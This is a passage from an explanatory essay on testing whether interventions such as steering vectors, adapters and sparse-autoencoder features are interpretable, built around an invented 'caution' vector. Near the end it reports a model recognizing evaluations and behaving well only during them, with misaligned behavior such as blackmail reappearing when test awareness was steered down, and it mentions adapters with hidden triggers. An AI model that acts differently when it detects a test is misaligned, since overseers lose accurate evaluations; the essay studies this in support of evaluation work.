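The guarantee fails if the concepts are probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. Suppose g gives "red wings" a probability of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. Both mean the wings are red, but f can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits Margeloiu and colleagues with first showing this leakage, in 2021, when g and f are trained together. Others later found it even when g is trained first.

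*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage that scrambles the concept information. A model that relies on the concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance. One current type of model stayed well above chance because its second stage uses information about the answer contained in the exact concept values. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

Adapters that act through SAE features have the same weakness, because the later layers receive the exact size of every change. With 65,536 feature directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the adapter can also combine features into directions that none of their labels describe. Retraining the adapter with random directions in place of the SAE's would test for this. If it reached a similar loss, the labels would explain little of what the original adapter had learned.

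## Which tests would justify calling an intervention interpretable?

Retraining with random directions would settle only one doubt about one kind of adapter. Calling an intervention "interpretable" can mean any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence. The component claim is about what the component reads and adds. The representation claim is that the base model already represents the concept that way. The mechanism claim is about how the change reaches the output, and the prediction claim is about what the modified model will do on new inputs.

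A fictional example shows how researchers could test whether an intervention is interpretable. Suppose they train a steering vector v at layer 15 of a chat model on 300 questions about money, health and travel. Each question has a careful answer and a careless one, and training makes the careful answers more probable. The researchers call the result a "caution" vector. All numbers about this vector are invented, but the studies that support each step are real.

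### Write the claim first

"Caution" is vague enough to fit almost any result. If v makes the model hedge, refuse or recommend insurance, someone could call each of these caution afterwards. So the researchers first write down a claim that could turn out to be false: "At strength 1, v makes the model recommend the safer of two options more often, on any subject, and changes little when nothing is at risk." They also write down what they expect to see:

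- On new questions, the model picks the safer option at least 20 percentage points more often.
- It does so even when the safer option is to act, such as calling an ambulance for chest pain.
- It doesn't hedge more on plain factual questions.
- Removing the direction of v from the unmodified model makes its choices less careful.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly recommends deriving a falsifiable prediction from an explanation and stating it in terms of the model's behavior, not only features and directions.

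The whole procedure then looks like this:

| Step | Claim it supports | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with random directions, an untrained version, shuffled labels and a plain prompt | Component | A control does as well as the intervention |
| Look at individual inputs | Prediction | The average improves, but many inputs move the wrong way |
| Retrain with new seeds and rewritten data | Representation | Each run finds a different direction |
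| Try new texts and near-miss concepts | Component, prediction | A different label fits the results better |
| Ablate the direction in the base model | Representation | Nothing changes, or everything gets worse |
| Compare with whole-state patching | Representation | The direction does more than the whole state, or almost nothing |
| Trace the effect through later layers | Mechanism | Removing the supposed pathway leaves the effect intact |
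| Vary the strength and measure side effects | Prediction | The effect appears only at strengths that damage the model |

### Choose the comparisons in advance

The researchers ask the model 200 new questions on which the safer option is to hold back. It recommends the safer option on 41% of them without v and on 78% with v. This 37-point increase exceeds the 20 points they predicted.

To check whether any push of that size would change the answers, they also try 20 random vectors of the same length, which give between 39% and 47%. A vector trained with the careful and careless labels shuffled gives 44%, so training on these texts isn't enough without the right labels. Prompting the model to be cautious gives 80%, so v isn't needed for this effect. The prompt also provides a standard for v's label, because it shows what behavior the model associates with the word "cautious".

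For a steering vector, the untrained version is its random starting point, rescaled to the trained vector's length. For a rank-one adapter, the untrained version does nothing because its write direction starts at zero, but its read direction starts with random values, so researchers can still label the texts on which it fires most. If those labels score as well as the trained adapter's labels, the trained adapter's score isn't evidence that it learned anything.

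### Random networks can produce good explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis methods of the time, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

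In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomized the network's weights.

Concept labels can also score well on models with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. One language model wrote a label for each feature and then used the label to judge which highlighted tokens had made the feature fire. In the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

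The labels for the random copies may well be accurate. A random network still gives each word the same starting vector every time, so a feature can fire on a particular word and a label can correctly name that word. The trained models differed in that their features fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, while the random copies' features mostly continued to fire on one or a few. So a high labeling score shows that the label matches a pattern in the text, but the model needn't have learned that pattern.

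Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized the SAE instead. SAEs with parts held at or near random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing facts through features, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. However, one of these controls is weaker than it sounds, because it let each feature direction move until its cosine with its random starting point fell to 0.8, which allows a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data.

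*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Run the same method on B random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. When this test was applied to sentiment probes on BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. A probe can often do well using only information about which words are in the text, and random layers preserve that information.

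The caution vector v passes the equivalent test, since none of the 20 random vectors matched it. Randomizing the entire chat model would be pointless because the model would write gibberish with or without v. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists milder options, such as randomizing a single block or shuffling the labels.

### Averages hide the inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 datasets of two-option questions, with a Llama model and a Qwen model. For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the model's preference for the option that showed the behavior the vector was meant to increase. A positive slope means the vector works as intended. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a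 negative slope, so adding the vector reduced the behavior.

Part of the variation came from irrelevant details. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was A, and others when it was B. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the data they used to compute the vectors.

The vectors also worked less well on average when the researchers changed the prompt. They transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behavior it doesn't already show.

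Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues repeated the exercise on 36 datasets with the Llama model in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Suppose the caution vector raises the preference for the safer option on 86% of the questions and lowers it on 14%. Those figures are more useful for predicting a single answer than the average gain of 37 points.

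### Retrain on different data as well as different seeds

Braun and colleagues also computed vectors for the same behavior from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The vectors worked about equally well, but their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

A direction can look unique until someone rewrites the prompts. With 200 to 500 examples of one kind of prompt, vectors from different samples had cosines above 0.99, so the researchers would have missed the effect of rewriting if they had only drawn new samples. The random starting point can also affect which vector gradient descent finds, as it did for the vectors that taught a model unnamed functions.

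In the example, the researchers train v five times with different seeds and twice more on reworded data. The cosines between the vectors range from only 0.1 to 0.4, but all seven vectors raise the share of safer choices by 30 to 40 percentage points. Retraining therefore reproduces the effect but not the direction. The researchers can call each one "a vector that makes the model choose more safely", but they have no good reason to call any of them "the model's caution direction".

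### Near misses

A near miss is a different concept that would have produced the same results in training. It can be something nobody had in mind.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a clear case with NormBank, a dataset that classes behavior in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They computed steering vectors from multiple-choice questions where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. Suppose a vector is meant to move answers from "taboo" to "expected", and A now means expected. The vector should favor A if it encodes the meaning, but still favor C if it encodes the old letter.

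The vectors mostly carried the old label. With the original letters, they raised the score of the target answer over the opposite one by 4.63 more than random vectors of equal length did, averaged over four models. Under the five other letter assignments, the old letter still gained 3.00 to 4.13. The answer with the right meaning gained between −0.97 and 2.18, and its gain was negative in both assignments that moved all three letters. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, and it didn't depend on the order of the options.

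Gao and colleagues then isolated the part of each vector that lay along the directions that most influenced which letter the model chose. This part had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. Anyone who tested these vectors only with the original letters would have seen a large, specific effect that beat random controls, and would have called it steering towards social norms.

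The result varies with the task. On a dataset of moral judgments about everyday actions, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they followed the letter overall, except in Qwen. So researchers have to run this test for each vector.

The caution researchers now look for near misses of their own. In their training data, the careful answer nearly always advised against doing something, so a vector for caution and a vector for holding back would have done equally well. A vector for sounding unsure might have too. They write 100 questions on which the safer option is to act, and 100 factual questions with settled answers. The invented results are:

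| Added to the model | Safer option chosen when it means acting | Factual answers that hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 6% |
| Caution vector v | 58% | 47% |
| Random vectors (average) | 83% | 7% |
| Prompt asking for caution | 93% | 11% |

The vector v fails because it makes the model less likely to recommend an ambulance for chest pain and makes it hedge about the boiling point of water. The prompt changes the first column in the opposite direction, so the model does have a more sensible notion of caution, which v doesn't represent.

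### Does the base model use this direction?

The researchers next remove the part of each activation that lies along v and leave the rest of the model unchanged. On the original 200 questions, the model's share of safer choices goes from 41% to 40%, about the same change as when they remove random directions.

A null result like this is ambiguous, because networks often have backup components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating either node alone changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. Someone could therefore explain the output by A alone or by B alone, and ablating the node they left out would not prove them wrong.

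Setting a node to a value it wouldn't normally have does separate the explanations. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way, so both nodes belong in the explanation.

Activation patching is this second kind of test. The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user can afford to lose the money. Copying the whole activation at layer 15 from one prompt to the other raises the log odds of the safer option by 0.50. Copying only the part along v raises them by 0.04. So the model carries relevant information at layer 15, but hardly any of it lies along v, and the representation claim fails. If copying the part along v had raised the log odds more than copying the whole activation, training could have created the extra effect, as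 with the misleading directions that patching can produce.

The mechanism claim would take much more work. The researchers would have to find the later components that respond to v and show that they are both necessary and sufficient for the effect, as with the backdoor circuits in TopKLoRA. They haven't tried this, so they shouldn't make the claim.

### How strong, and at what cost?

Suppose the gain in safer choices on the first 200 questions is 18 points at strength 0.5, 37 at strength 1, and 41 at strength 2. The model's scores on an unrelated knowledge test at those strengths are 71%, 70%, and 51%. The usable range is then about 0.5 to 1. Reporting the 41-point gain without the 20-point loss would be misleading.

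It would help to know in advance whether steering will work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a measure that needs no training. For a set of prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of", it applies the logit lens at layer ℓ and computes

A(ℓ) = share of prompts for which the right answer ranks first

Billa tested it on 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, and steered each model towards one of the answers with a difference of means. The highest value of A over all layers predicted the largest gain in that answer's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Ordinary probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect, so their accuracy could not replace A as a predictor.

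Part of the correlation comes from the many concepts for which both A and the steering effect are close to zero. Among sets where A exceeded 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or more in three others. The measure also seems to need carefully matched prompts. On more varied prompts, the correlation between concepts was 0.18 and not significant.

Two of the failures are informative. For odd and even numbers, A reached 0.27 but steering did almost nothing, because the vector didn't point towards the word "odd". For gender, A was 0.50 and the gain was only 0.012. Billa argues that the target word already had a probability of about 0.4, leaving little room to improve. That isn't very convincing, since the probability could still have risen by about 0.6.

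The measure A can predict that a vector will work without giving evidence that its label is correct. A is high where the answer can already be easily read off as an output token, usually in the last quarter of the layers. Steering there may work by raising the score of a particular token. Gao and colleagues found that their vectors followed the old letters mainly in later layers, which fits this explanation. Billa's main experiments also didn't cover vectors that should affect whole answers, such as one for caution.

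Other predictors use the data from which the vector is computed. Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the activation differences from individual pairs point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples separate cleanly along the vector. Braun (2026) concludes in a longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction is too simple to capture the behavior.

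*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict Braun and colleagues, reporting no meaningful relationship between separation and steering quality across 50 behaviors. But the two studies may have measured separation differently. Braun and colleagues divided the gap between the two groups by their spread, while the study of 50 behaviors used the size of the gap. Groups with a gap of 10 and a spread of 20 overlap heavily, but groups with a gap of 2 and a spread of 0.5 barely overlap.

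### What is left of "caution"?

The researchers can still defend a narrower claim: "At strengths from 0.5 to 1, adding v at layer 15 makes this model recommend holding back more often on most questions of the kinds we tested, and makes it hedge more."

They chose this wording after seeing the results, so they need to test it on fresh questions. If the wording holds up, they know how the vector changes the answers and can predict its average effect. They still can't claim that the model represents caution along v, or that they know how v works. The vector may still be useful, perhaps in a product that should never encourage risky investments. It would be a bad choice for a medical assistant, though nobody would have guessed that from its name or the first test.

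### Mechanism or usefulness?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether a result like this is good enough. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, but it now judges methods mainly by whether they help with a concrete task. Its best example involves a steering vector.

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become good at recognizing tests and behaved well during them. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the best vector from a single pair of prompts and had a very incomplete understanding of what was going on inside the model. If they had waited to understand the mechanism before using the vector, they would have released the model with a misleading test result.

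Google DeepMind also argues that testing methods on tasks helps researchers avoid fooling themselves. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, but says it learned far more about the value of SAEs from trying to use them. For example, it had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, makes the case for requiring a mechanism. Its best argument is that understanding why a method works helps people predict when it will stop working. Someone who fixes software by switching settings until the problem disappears, without finding the cause, can't tell which later change will bring it back. Future models will probably be very different from current ones, and a method that people understand is more likely to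 keep working on them, or at least to fail with some warning. The post also points out that different internal processes can produce the same behavior, so a scheming model may be hard to distinguish from an honest one by its answers alone.

A critical reply to the post argues that this standard is probably out of reach. To be certain of an explanation, a person would have to rule out every hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could invalidate it, and a large model has too much detail for that. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. If the goal is only a more reliable explanation, it is unclear how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one. These objections seem right about completely understanding a whole model, but they are less of a problem for a single vector, where researchers could at least trace the main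 pathways.

The pragmatic example also depends on some understanding of the intervention. Google DeepMind says that a core difficulty is checking that a change in behavior comes from lower awareness of being tested rather than from a side effect of the vector. Several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests, yet didn't make it blackmail anyone. To decide which vector gives the true rate of misalignment, the researchers need some evidence that each one does what its label says. Usefulness isn't enough evidence, because a vector that simply made the model behave worse would also look useful. Comparing each vector with random vectors and near misses would help, and neither comparison requires knowing the full mechanism.

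### Which uses need which claim?

The prediction claim is enough for a developer who wants to change a chatbot's tone, as long as the developer tests the vector on the kinds of conversation the chatbot will have and keeps checking them. The vector's label hardly matters for this purpose, so a name like "number 12" would work just as well.

An auditor who has to describe somebody else's adapter needs the component claim as well. The adapter may respond to a trigger that appears in none of the test conversations, so good average behavior isn't enough. The auditor has to know what activates it, and may not be able to find a precise trigger, such as a three-digit code, with current methods.

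Scientists who use a vector as evidence about the base model need the representation claim to be true. If a paper concludes that a model has a direction for caution, the patching and retraining tests matter most, and a successful steering test is nearly irrelevant.

The mechanism claim matters most where people can't test the behavior they care about, as with rare emergencies, future models, and any model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Past successes give little reason to trust predictions about these cases. A partial mechanism could be enough if it explains the behavior in question. The caution researchers, for example, wouldn't need to trace every effect of v to rely on it in emergencies, but they would need to know why it makes the model advise against calling an ambulance.
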